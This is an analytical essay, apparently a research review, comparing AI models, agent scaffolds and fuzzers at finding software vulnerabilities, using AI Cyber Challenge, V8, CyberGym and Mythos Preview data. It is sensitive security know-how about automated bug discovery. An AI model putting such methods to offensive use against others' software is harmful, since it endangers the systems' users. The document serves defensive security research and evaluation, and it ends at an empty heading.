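42-b3yond-6ug came sixth but earned the second-highest score for proofs, with a system that relied mainly on fuzzers. It lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software. Proof points also depend on speed, so they aren't a count of bugs, but this result is good evidence that a fuzzing-led system could compete with model-led ones at finding them.

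Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap in scores. Team Atlanta kept scoring through all seven phases of the final, while Trail of Bits and Theori stopped gaining ground after the third and fourth phases. The most likely trigger was a Wireshark challenge in phase three. The compiled files for its 47 fuzzing harnesses took up about 1 TB, enough to crash a system that didn't manage its disk space carefully. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Even Atlantis, the winning system, silently failed on every challenge based on POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

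The finalists missed some bugs within their reach because of smaller faults in their systems. One planted bug crashed the program only on the second execution. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some systems tried an input once and discarded it when the program didn't crash. Another bug was an integer overflow that AddressSanitizer doesn't detect. Several teams had included the right sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the bug correctly.

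Accuracy penalties put Trail of Bits ahead of Theori for second place. Without them, Theori would have had about 227 points and Trail of Bits about 220. Only 62% of Theori's proofs and 32% of its patches were correct, mostly because of bursts of submissions like those that hurt Fuzzing Brain.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that standard techniques, a plain fuzzer and a simple patching agent, would have placed in the top three if the whole system had stayed up throughout the final. Fuzzing alone would not have done so, because the 34 bugs that the baseline found were worth at most 68 points as proofs, well below sixth place. The patching agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received a working proof for each bug and correctly patched 31 of the 63. Several of them built Atlantis, which makes their conclusion more believable because it gives Atlantis's special techniques less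 credit for the win. But they ran their tests without the contest's scheduling and disk problems, which defeated most of the teams.

### Two counts of the real vulnerabilities

The finalists also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12.

The most likely reason for the difference is timing. DARPA published its count on 8 August 2025, when it announced the winners, while the study came out a year later and drew on the full contest database. DARPA also corrected its announcement, which originally gave 70 planted bugs instead of 63. The later count has seven more vulnerabilities but only one more patch. The organisers may have taken longer to confirm crashes that had no patch, though the two counts may also use different rules for what qualifies. Either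 way, the baseline's 34 covers only planted bugs, so it can't show how many of the real bugs a fuzzer alone would have found.

### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on Chrome's JavaScript engine

The contest baseline used general-purpose fuzzing. A fuzzer that experts have built for one type of program should do better. In October 2026, Google published *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), which compares such a fuzzer with a model-based agent. Google runs both tools on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, generates JavaScript programs, so its developers have already solved the problem of producing well-formed input. The agent, Big Sleep, grew out of Project Zero's Naptime.

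In an early test of Google's Big Sleep, Project Zero (2024) gave it recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked it to review the code for similar bugs. It found one that 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing had missed, SecurityWeek reported. Even so, the Big Sleep team thought at the time that a fuzzer made for a specific target would probably be at least as effective.

By 2026 both tools were searching V8's new code automatically. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually picks up a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the new changes and writes a test case for any bug it discovers. Both file their reports through the same system, ClusterFuzz. Groß counted the reports from April to September 2026, because Big Sleep's automatic pipeline started in April:

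| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classified as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep led in the raw count partly because it initially reported many configuration and integration faults, such as a mechanism that didn't properly block unsafe settings. These faults were real but had little effect on security, so Groß kept only the reports classified as vulnerabilities, which put Fuzzilli well ahead.

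That lead was also misleading, because ClusterFuzz can file two reports of one bug if the stack traces differ slightly. It once filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it later the same day because the test case no longer caused a crash. An engineer had probably just fixed the same bug under another report. Groß therefore counted only reports that at least one fix referred to and that developers had not marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. 21% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports met this standard, compared with 47% of Big Sleep's.

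Groß calls the result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep. If the two tools were equally productive, a gap of 45 to 37 or larger would arise by chance more than 40% of the time. Groß created Fuzzilli and Google owns both tools, so he has no obvious reason to favour the model. Google's Chrome team has used language models to improve its fuzzing since 2023, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). If any of that work went into Fuzzilli, some of its 37 finds may be partly due to models.

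Fuzzilli, a purpose-built fuzzer developed over several years, performed about as well as a 2026 model on V8, whereas a general-purpose fuzzer found 4 of 23 Java bugs in the contest. But most projects don't have an equivalent of Fuzzilli, and V8 is unusually well tested. Groß leaves other targets and fuzzers to future work.

### How many bugs both tools find

Equal totals don't show whether the tools are interchangeable, because they might be finding the same bugs or entirely different ones. Groß estimates the overlap at 25% from the bug tracker and roughly 60% from experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023.

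He doesn't specify in his summary what the percentages are shares of. The most natural reading is that they are shares of all the distinct vulnerabilities found by either tool. If both tools found *m* of these, there are 45 + 37 − *m* in total, so a 25% overlap means *m* / (82 − *m*) = 0.25 and *m* is about 16. Big Sleep alone would then have found about 29 and Fuzzilli alone about 21. If the 25% is a share of Fuzzilli's 37, the two tools found only about 9 in common.

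Groß notes that the tracker method tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that engineers may fix a bug that one tool reports before the other has time to find it. The experiments avoid this problem by testing which of the older vulnerabilities each approach could have found. However, they could overestimate overlap, because a model might have learned about a 2023 vulnerability in training. Unless the experiments ruled this out, the true overlap could be below 60%.

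These figures allow a rough estimate of the fuzzer's share of all bugs, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If Fuzzilli is as likely to find a bug that Big Sleep found as any other bug, its share of Big Sleep's finds estimates its share of all the bugs that exist. With 16 bugs in common, that share is 16/45, or about 36%, which implies about 104 bugs in total, 38 of which neither tool found. If the 60% overlap applied to the same bugs, 31 would be in common, and Fuzzilli's share would be about 69%. Both tools probably find the easy bugs, however, which would violate the method's assumption and make these shares too high. Early fixes would make the 36% too low.

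Even at 60% overlap, about 40% of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two approaches. Some differences come from how the tools work. For example, a fault in the mechanism that blocks unsafe settings may never crash the engine, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes would probably miss it. In a 2023 talk on Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith also said that fuzzing has difficulty finding concurrency bugs, which involve several parts of a program running at once. Fuzzilli keeps generating programs that exercise V8, while Big Sleep starts from a specific change. A fuzzer might therefore have the advantage when a bug depends on an odd combination of features that a reader of the latest change wouldn't think to try.

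Groß recommends that software vendors run both. He doesn't compare their cost per bug, because Google has worked on making ClusterFuzz efficient but hasn't yet done so for Big Sleep. A vendor who can afford only one can't tell from these results which would find more vulnerabilities for the same money.

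## What changes when only the model or only the scaffold is swapped

Fuzzilli and Big Sleep differ in almost every part, so we can't tell from their near-tie on V8 how much of Big Sleep's success came from its model. Most accounts of AI bug hunting have the same problem, because a new model usually comes with new prompts, better tools and a bigger budget. In 2025 and 2026, several groups changed one of these factors and kept the rest fixed to separate their effects, and their results depend heavily on what they kept fixed.

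### How to divide the credit

Suppose researchers run a weak and a strong model on the same code, each with and without a scaffold, and count the bugs they find. These numbers are invented:

| | No scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2 | 6 |
| Strong model | 10 | 24 |

The weak model alone finds 2 bugs, and the strong model with the scaffold finds 24. The share of this 22-bug gain credited to the scaffold depends on which change comes first. Adding the scaffold first raises the count from 2 to 6, so the scaffold gets credit for 4 bugs and the better model for the other 18. Upgrading the model first raises the count from 2 to 10, so the model gets credit for 8 and the scaffold for 14. People who think the scaffold matters more, or the model, can therefore choose the order that supports their view.

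Averaging the two orders attributes 13 bugs to the model and 9 to the scaffold. This splits the total fairly but hides that the scaffold adds 10 more bugs with the strong model than with the weak one. This difference (24 − 10 − 6 + 2 = 10) is the **interaction**. A positive interaction means the model and scaffold reinforce each other, and a negative one means one substitutes for the other.

Fort and Sanfilippo disagree about whether the system or the model matters more, but both expect improvements to one to matter less when the other is already strong. Fort argues that a good system makes up for a weak model, and Sanfilippo argues that a smart model makes the pipeline less important.

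Which model gains more from a scaffold can depend on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or as the number of additional bugs found. In the invented table, the scaffold triples the weak model's bug count and multiplies the strong model's by only 2.4, but the strong model gains more additional bugs.

The number of attempts is a third factor. If researchers run a scaffolded system five times and a bare model once, part of the scaffold's apparent contribution comes from the extra attempts.

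### Different models in one scaffold

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the *CyberGym* benchmark from 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets the source code and a short description of the bug, and must write an input that crashes the faulty version under a sanitizer but not the repaired one. The researchers ran eleven models in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with at most 100 steps per task. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, solving 17.9% of the tasks, while three models specialised for software engineering solved 2.0% or less.

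The descriptions reveal much of what the agent would otherwise have to find, so Wang and colleagues also ran OpenHands without descriptions on the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Neither model could have remembered these bugs from training. However, GPT-5 ran with high reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model work longer before it answers, so the gap isn't due to the weights alone.

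David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested three models on six bugs linked to Mythos Preview, including the FreeBSD overflow, the OpenBSD flaw and FFmpeg's slice-number bug. They gave each model the file or files containing the bug and tools for reading source code. One agent looked for a bug and another checked its finding, each limited to 30 tool calls and 15 minutes. Each model had three attempts per bug, and David and Gervais decided by hand whether a finding matched the bug.

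| Model, as labelled | FreeBSD overflow | FFmpeg JPEG-XS bug | Other four bugs | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 12 | $3.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 | $4.89 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 | $0.19 |

The Claude row is probably mislabelled. David and Gervais list the model's identifier as claude-opus-4-20250514, which belongs to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The table is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-5.5 beats older models than that it beats Opus 4.7.

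Kimi K2 reported the most suspected bugs, 21, and none was the FreeBSD overflow. It had flagged that overflow every time Fort showed it the faulty function alone, but in this test it had to search two files totaling 2,946 lines.

The zeros are as hard to interpret as Sanfilippo's failed attempts, because a model with a 5% chance of finding a bug on each attempt would miss it in all three attempts 86% of the time. Recall from training is unlikely to have inflated the scores, because the bugs became public in 2026 and two of the three models date from 2025.

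In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) searched for undisclosed bugs in a production program that passes requests to language models. Their scaffold, the open-source DeepSec, uses pattern matching to pick out suspicious files, has an agent examine them, and then has the same model recheck each finding. The models' training data may have included the program's public source code, but not reports of these flaws.

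The experiment covered 24 combinations of model and agent software, with two runs of each, and 15 of these combinations used the same agent software, mini-SWE. Among those 15, the average number of confirmed security flaws per run varied about tenfold, from 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 121 for GLM-5.3. Price was a poor guide to performance. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, found 96 flaws per run at $0.37 each, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found 46.5 at $2.90 each.

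These counts also depend on how strictly each model judged its own findings. Later review found that 680 of the 1,232 reports that models had explicitly rejected were correct. Many were duplicates of findings the model had kept, but the models discarded about 10% of the real findings. A model that is stricter with its own findings can therefore look worse at finding bugs than it is.

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five models 12 hours to explore each of 11 C programs, starting from inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours. The models' average scores for reaching new code were fairly close, from 0.25 to 0.31, where 1 means full coverage. Confirmed bugs ranged from none for Qwen3.7-Max to seven for a preview of its successor, Qwen3.8-Max. The counts are small, but they suggest that models differ more in noticing bugs than in reaching new code.

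Other model comparisons are less informative:

- **Cloudflare.** In Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company describes running Mythos Preview and other frontier models through one scaffold on its own code. The others found "a fair number" of the same bugs but often stopped before combining them into a working attack. Cloudflare gives no counts. Its copy of Mythos Preview also lacked the extra safeguards built into generally available models, so refusals could explain some of the gap.
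- **The Fuzzing Brain leaderboard.** Sheng and colleagues restrict their system to one model at a time and give it an hour on each of 36 practice challenges from the AI Cyber Challenge. They supply the fuzzing harness that reaches the bug, which removes a large part of the search. A patch earns three times as many points as a proof, so a model can rank highly because it is good at repairs. Newer models may also have seen the challenges in training.
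- **Firefox.** The jump from Opus 4.6's 22 Firefox vulnerabilities to Mythos Preview's 271 wasn't a controlled model swap. In a separate Anthropic test on SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials and Opus 4.6 in 2, but that test measured exploit writing.

### Different scaffolds around one model

The earliest controlled test comes from Glazunov and Brand's 2024 work on Naptime. Adding AddressSanitizer to CyberSecEval 2, with nothing else changed, roughly doubled two models' success rates. Both models are now obsolete, and the test programs were small.

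On CyberGym, swapping the whole agent changed the success rate less than swapping the model. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four agents: OpenHands, OpenAI's Codex command-line agent, and two agents designed for hacking competitions. Each cost about $2 per task, and their success rates were similar, with the best at roughly 10%. Across different models in OpenHands, the success rate ranged from under 2% to 17.9%.

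This favours the view that the model matters most, but only for a narrow range of scaffolds. All four agents let a model run commands in a loop, and none was a full cyber reasoning system that runs fuzzers alongside its models. Every CyberGym bug came from OSS-Fuzz, so a fuzzer had already found it, and the benchmark can't measure how well any agent finds bugs that fuzzers miss.

Some of the CyberGym bugs could have been in the training data. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the bugs disclosed before its training cutoff and 5.6% of those disclosed later. The gap could easily be due to chance, because there were only 142 later bugs. Three other models showed no such drop.

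Because the agents' successes overlapped little, Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents complement each other. At least one of the four solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice the best single rate. But running one agent four times would also have solved more tasks than running it once. If every task were equally hard, four independent runs at 9.4% each would solve 33%. Without repeated runs of the same agent, it is unclear how much of the gain came from using different scaffolds.

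*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) tests the scaffold argument more directly because it varies the division of labour that companies such as Cloudflare recommend. Its system, AFuzz, searches for logic bugs in V8 by starting from an old bug, working out the underlying mistake and looking for the same mistake elsewhere.

One old V8 bug occurred because a compiler stored a count in 16 bits, which can't hold a number above 65,535. AFuzz found the same mistake in another V8 compiler, although the code and the triggering program looked completely different. A fuzzer that mutated the old test case would probably not have found the second bug.

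Park and Yun kept the model fixed at Claude Opus 4.6 and compared a single agent with pipelines of three and four specialised agents. All of them got the same detailed instructions, apart from the description of the stages. These are the results at high reasoning effort:

| Design | Bugs found for about $1,000 | Old bugs examined for that money | Bugs found from 100 old bugs | Cost of examining 100 |
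|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8 | 82 | 8 | $1,189 |
| Three stages | 3 | 62 | 3 | $1,583 |
| Four stages | 3 | 39 | 9 | $2,846 |

With the same number of starting points, the four-stage pipeline did about as well as the single agent but cost 2.4 times as much. With the same budget, the single agent found 8 bugs to the pipeline's 3 because it got through twice as many starting points. If the two designs were equally productive per dollar, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time, so the evidence for the single agent is weak. There is even less evidence that more stages help.

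The single agent still had some scaffolding, because it ran in Claude Code, which let it create sub-agents and keep a to-do list. Park and Yun observed that it often used both. The model was therefore dividing up the work itself, as one would expect from Anthropic's minimal approach.

The stages may matter more at lower reasoning effort. At low effort, the four-stage pipeline found four bugs from 100 old ones and the single agent found none. At medium effort, the pipeline found three and the single agent found four. This may be a negative interaction, in which extra reasoning can do some of the same work as the scaffold.

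The old bugs seem to have helped more than the stages. Park and Yun removed the old bugs, along with the stage that analysed them, and told the system to look for bugs in the same parts of V8. Across the three effort levels, the system then found two bugs for about $3,100, compared with nine for about $3,000 when it had the old bugs. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. This part of the scaffold gives the model a place to look and a kind of mistake to look for, much as Cloudflare's attack scenarios do.

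Training data is less of a worry here because AFuzz found new bugs. In the full campaign, it reported 40 V8 bugs, three of which others had already reported, and earned $35,000 in rewards.

Park and Yun also tried two open-weights models. The scaffold did little for Gemma 4, which often made badly formed tool requests and found nothing when given 100 old bugs as starting points. GLM-5.1 found one bug from 27 starting points. This GLM result doesn't establish their conclusion that neither model is competitive yet, because a model with Opus 4.6's best rate of nine per 100 would find one bug or none from 27 starting points about 29% of the time.

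Cloudflare makes the opposite case, using a single model in different scaffolds. Its engineers first pointed a generic coding agent at whole repositories. They estimate that before the prompt fills up, one session on 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the code that needs checking, so *c*, the chance that the system examines the faulty code, would be about 0.001. Park and Yun's agents avoided this problem because each one started from a single old bug.

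The largest gains from a scaffold come from Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *CODE-AUGUR*. Their scaffold targets a gap in most agents' testing, which checks the bugs an agent suspects but not the code it has decided is safe. It works like this:

1. The agent reads a piece of code and either reports a suspected bug or judges the code safe.
2. If it judges the code safe, it writes its reason into the program as an assertion, a check that stops the program if a stated condition is false.
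3. A fuzzer tries to make the assertion fail.
4. A failure means either that the code has a bug or that the agent's reason was wrong. In the second case, the agent corrects the assertion and the fuzzer tries again.

In Little CMS, a colour-management library, an agent could reasonably conclude that two parts of the program always agree on how many colour channels an image has. A wildcard setting skips the check that they match, and the program may later read 13 channels from a four-byte buffer. An assertion that the counts match fails as soon as they differ, whereas an ordinary fuzzer gets no signal until the bad read.

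Luo and colleagues report that CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than Claude Code and Team Atlanta's Atlantis, across two benchmarks and two models. They built CODE-AUGUR themselves, and the benchmarks contain public bugs that the models could have seen in training. Remembering those bugs should help every system that uses the same model, so it probably affects the total each system finds more than the gaps between systems. CODE-AUGUR also found 22 new vulnerabilities, 16 of which developers have fixed or confirmed.

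### Taking away the feedback

Shi and colleagues also measured how much feedback on test inputs helps an agent with one step of bug hunting, writing an input that makes a program take a particular branch. They chose 60 branches that the fuzzer AFL++ had reached in 16 C and C++ programs. In one version of the test, the agent got only the source code. In the other, it could also submit inputs to a checker that scored how close they came to the branch.

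Each model had one trial per branch, with up to 24 hours. These are the success rates in Claude Code:

| Model | Source code only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% |

Feedback raised the average from 19.3% to 36.4%. The three models that did worst without it gained more than 20 percentage points each, while Qwen3.8-Max gained 5, or three branches. So feedback largely made up for weak code reading, which was less of a problem for the best model. Sanfilippo predicts this kind of negative interaction.

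Most of the gain from feedback came after agents reached the right function. They reached it in 75.2% of trials with feedback and 62.6% without. Once there, they satisfied the branch condition 48.4% of the time with feedback and 30.8% without.

The models couldn't have memorised the answers, because a fuzzer had produced the successful inputs and Shi and colleagues kept them hidden. But reaching a branch is only part of finding a bug, as the OpenJPEG crash showed. The checker also gives an agent both feedback and extra attempts, so the test measures their combined effect. Among these studies, this test and the re-run of CyberSecEval 2 come closest to removing a conventional tool, but none of the studies isolates the effect of the debugger.

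### Attempts and reasoning effort

Running the same system again sometimes helps more than improving it. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's scans, two runs of the same model together found 10% to 47% more flaws than an average single run. GLM-5.3, for example, found 121 flaws in an average run and 160 in two.

Running different models uncovered still more flaws. The 24 combinations together found 265, of which GLM-5.3's two runs found 60%, and 38 were each found by only one model. A company that runs many models, as AISLE does, should therefore expect to beat a single strong model partly because its models find different flaws and partly because it does more runs, and either effect can be mistaken for the benefit of a good scaffold.

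To measure how often a success repeats, Park and Yun took the starting points that had led to 21 bugs and ran each design on them five more times. At high effort, the four-stage pipeline found the right bug in 32 of 105 runs, or 30%, and found 15 of the 21 at least once. If every bug had a 30% chance per run, five runs would have found 17 or 18 of them on average. The shortfall suggests that some bugs are much harder to find again than others. The single agent found 13 of the 21 at least once, and the three-stage pipeline found 8.

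Reasoning effort is separate from both the weights and the scaffold, and it can matter more than either. On 300 of the CyberGym tasks, GPT-5 solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, using the same agent and the same 100-step limit. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only slightly from its thinking mode. Sonnet 4 therefore looks much stronger than GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but weaker than GPT-5 with high reasoning.

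### Studies that change both

Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran an experiment close to the invented table. They chose four models and gave each a short prompt, then a detailed one with categories of vulnerability and advice on avoiding false reports. A third version added a map of which functions call which, produced by CodeQL, a conventional code-analysis tool. The table shows confirmed security flaws per run, averaged over two runs:

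| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and call map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

They emphasise that the percentage gain from the short prompt to the full version shrinks as models get stronger: 96% for Gemma, 38% for GLM, 20% for Composer and zero for GPT-5.5. But the number of additional flaws found doesn't decline steadily with model strength, at 12.5, 11.5, 14.5 and zero respectively.

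Gains that came from the prompt are also attributed to the call map. Adding the map to the detailed prompt helped only Gemma, and GLM-5.1 found nearly 30 fewer flaws with the map than without it. Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that their headline comparison combines the two changes.

With the detailed prompt as the scaffold, switching to it from the short prompt adds 41 flaws for GLM-5.1 and 6.5 for GPT-5.5. Switching from GLM-5.1 to GPT-5.5 adds 49.5 flaws under the short prompt and 15 under the detailed one. Averaged over both orders, the model accounts for about 32 flaws and the prompt for about 24, with an interaction of −34.5. When GPT-5.5 replaces Composer-2.5 instead, it finds 7.5 more flaws under the short prompt but 5 fewer under the detailed one.

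Factors other than the prompt could have affected these results. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's agent software, Composer in Cursor's, and GLM and Gemma in mini-SWE, so every model swap except the one between GLM and Gemma also changed part of the scaffold. GLM-5.1's runs cost about $71 each with the detailed prompt and $13 with the short one, so some of its gain may have come from doing more work. A model's count with the short prompt could also shift by a third between runs, which could explain GPT-5.5's gain of 6.5 but not GLM's gain of 41.

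A repeat of the comparison used 21 known bugs in C and C++ programs and gave each model the faulty file. The call map helped all four models find only one or two more bugs each, and the 21 bugs had been public long enough to be in the training data.

Shi and colleagues found an interaction in the other direction. They ran five of their models in a second general-purpose scaffold, Terminus 2, as well as in Claude Code. With feedback, the five averaged 7.2% in Terminus 2 and 33.0% in Claude Code. Two models from one developer make a convenient square:

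| | Terminus 2 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.0% | 41.7% |

Here, changing the scaffold adds 22 or 32 points, depending on the model, and changing the model adds 8 or 18, depending on the scaffold. The averages are about 27 points for the scaffold and 13 for the model. The interaction is +10, as in the invented example, but here the scaffold has the larger effect. The model makers' own agents didn't do better. Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in Kimi Code and 35.0% in Claude Code.

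The two experiments may disagree because they changed different parts of the scaffold. A detailed prompt supplies security knowledge, which a strong model may already have in its weights. The agent software affects how well a model can use what it knows, and bad software reduces a strong model's performance more than a weak one's. If this is right, written expertise should become less valuable as models improve, but good tools and a reliable loop should remain valuable. The experiments are too small, and their tasks too different, to confirm this.

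A scaffold may also suit only the model its designers used. The design of *MetaVul* (2026) could test this. An agent revises a scaffold using feedback from one model, and the finished scaffold then runs unchanged on that model and on a different one. The test set, PrimeVul, involves judging whether a given function is vulnerable, not searching a codebase.

Comparisons of published scores are usually less careful. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), for example, reports CyberGym results for open models that ran in the same Claude Code set-up, next to developer-reported scores for closed models. A gap between the two groups could come from the weights, the scaffold or the number of attempts.

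### The cells still missing

None of these studies tests all four cells of the invented table on real bug hunting. The "no scaffold" column has the least data. Galea Curmi and Wilde's short prompt still ran inside DeepSec, which chose the files and rechecked the findings, and Terminus 2 is itself a scaffold. Fort and Semgrep tested bare models, but on two bugs they already knew about and with different amounts of help.

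A strong model has been tested in a strong scaffold, but without a matching comparison. Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview in its full pipeline but didn't publish counts for the other models, and Anthropic ran it with a short prompt and no elaborate pipeline. Nobody in these studies ran both Mythos Preview and a cheap model in both setups, on the same undisclosed bugs and with the same budget. The full AI Cyber Challenge systems have a similar gap, since the Fuzzing Brain leaderboard changes the model but keeps the scaffold.

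The main practical obstacle is the number of repeats needed. If one set-up finds a bug in 5% of attempts and another in 10%, researchers would need about 435 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. David and Gervais made three. Their GPT-5.5 attempts cost $3.38 on average, so testing all four combinations of model and scaffold on one such bug would cost about $5,900.

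## What happens when no crash confirms a bug

Most of the bugs in the experiments so far make a program crash, usually under a sanitizer. Bugs that cause no crash offer another way to test how much the tools and the weights each contribute. If fuzzers and sanitizers supply most of the capability, AI systems should do much worse on these bugs, because neither tool would detect them. If the weights supply most of it, a model should still find many of them by reading the code.

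Without a crash to confirm a bug, results could fall because the model misses the bug or because it reports the bug among many false alarms. Both problems appeared in Heelan's test of o3, which couldn't run any code. Mozilla, by contrast, confirmed every Firefox report from a search in which Opus 4.6 could use crashes to check its findings. The models and targets differ, so this comparison is only a rough indication of how much such a check helps.

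### Rules that belong to one program

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates "universal properties", which every program should have, from "arbitrary properties", which are specific to one program. Memory safety is universal, so one sanitizer can check it everywhere. A rule that each voter votes only once is specific to voting software. If a fuzzer generated a second vote from the same person, a program that failed to enforce the rule would accept the vote and exit normally.

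OpenAI gives an example from business software in which one service records reimbursement requests, another approves them and a third sends the money. If nothing checks who may edit a request, a user could change a colleague's approved amount from $50 to $500. If the edit doesn't trigger a new approval, the payment service pays the higher amount. Each service does what it was programmed to do, and the fault appears only when someone compares the whole process with the company's rules.

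Even when an oracle exists, it can be too crude to help. In the AI Cyber Challenge, hangs in PDFBox looked so alike that systems treated different bugs as one.

### Anthropic's study of logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) tests language models on bugs of this kind, which break a program's implicit rules, or **invariants**. It tries four methods on historical logic bugs, also looks for previously unknown ones, and concludes that the simplest methods worked best.

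The Italian news site TecnoAndroid says the best approach is agentic code review, in which the model explores the software instead of giving an opinion on one excerpt. It also cites Anthropic as saying that the models could find the bugs without human guidance or supporting tools. This is evidence against the strong version of the tools view, because the models could still find them without a sanitizer. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 also reported in August 2026 that its NOVA system had found access-control flaws in open-source projects, and a program with such flaws can appear to work normally.

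Even an agent working "without supporting tools" needs a scaffold, because reviewing a codebase requires at least a way to open files and a loop that returns their contents to the model. In Semgrep's experiment, strong models given a whole file and a single request almost always missed the Mythos bugs, which suggests that the scaffold matters a lot.

Park and Yun's work on logic bugs in V8 weakly supports the preference for simple methods, since their single agent found more bugs for the same money than their staged pipelines did. But a pipeline did better at low reasoning effort, and Galea Curmi and Wilde's strongest model gained least from a detailed prompt. Simple methods may therefore be best only for people who can afford a strong model.

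Testing on historical bugs could also make simple methods look better than they are. If a model memorized a published bug during training, it can report the bug under almost any prompt, which narrows the gap in results between plain and elaborate prompts. Searching for unknown bugs avoids this problem.

### Votes and second opinions

Repeated review is much less useful without an oracle. Suppose four reviewers each have an independent one-in-three chance of noticing a bug. At least one of them will notice it about 80% of the time, and one report is enough if a crash can confirm it. Without a crash, the system needs another way to decide which reports to believe.

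Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a Copilot code review tier, the cheapest, in which four AI reviewers check a change and a comment is published only when enough of them flag the same issue. If "enough" meant two rather than one, and the reviewers' errors were unrelated, the chance of reporting the bug in my example would fall by about half, from 80% to 41%. A false alarm that each reviewer raises 10% of the time would appear in 5% of reviews instead of 34%.

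The more expensive tiers add a reviewer that checks the others' findings and can open files outside the proposed change. In one case a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but code in another file already handled that case. In the most accurate tier, 75% of comments pointed to real issues. That figure covers ordinary coding errors as well as security flaws, but on this evidence a second model seems to be a useful filter and a much less reliable way to confirm bugs than AddressSanitizer.

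GitHub's results also qualify the case for simple methods. On ReviewBench, a set of 219 proposed changes to open-source projects, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs for $3 per review. The best single-model set-up caught 61.3%. The gain is modest and could come more from the two models finding different bugs, as in Galea Curmi and Wilde's scans, than from the scaffold's design.

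### People as the check

When software can't tell whether a bug report is correct, a person has to check it. In the security company Forescout's study of networking software, also reported by Help Net Security, automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation about 80 more. Researchers confirmed 99 of 312 distinct candidates, or 32%. Validation averaged about 15 minutes per candidate and 49 minutes per confirmed vulnerability.

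The largest set of checked findings comes from Claude Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives figures compiled by Echo, a software supply-chain company. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from 281 open-source projects. (Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* reports just over a thousand projects scanned.) External security firms reviewed 1,900 candidates and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119.

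Echo warns that the 1,900 were probably not a random sample, and other published counts support this. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities*, the model rated 6,202 of the candidates high or critical, and independent researchers assessed 1,752 of these. If those 1,752 are among the 1,900, findings rated high or critical made up 92% of the reviewed sample but only 27% of all candidates. Reviewers would then have checked 28% of the findings rated high or critical and under 1% of the rest.

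The 90.8% is therefore mostly an estimate for findings that the model rated as serious. The model may have had better evidence for these, in which case a smaller share of the others would be real. If half of the unreviewed candidates were real, the full set of candidates would contain about 12,300 vulnerabilities, compared with 20,900 if the 90.8% rate held throughout.

The figure is also a poor guide to logic bugs. Carlini and colleagues had concentrated on memory corruption in Anthropic's earlier searches, and if the May candidates had a similar mix, a sanitizer had already confirmed many of them before anyone reviewed them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many false alarms the model produces before filtering.

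### Why severity ratings fell

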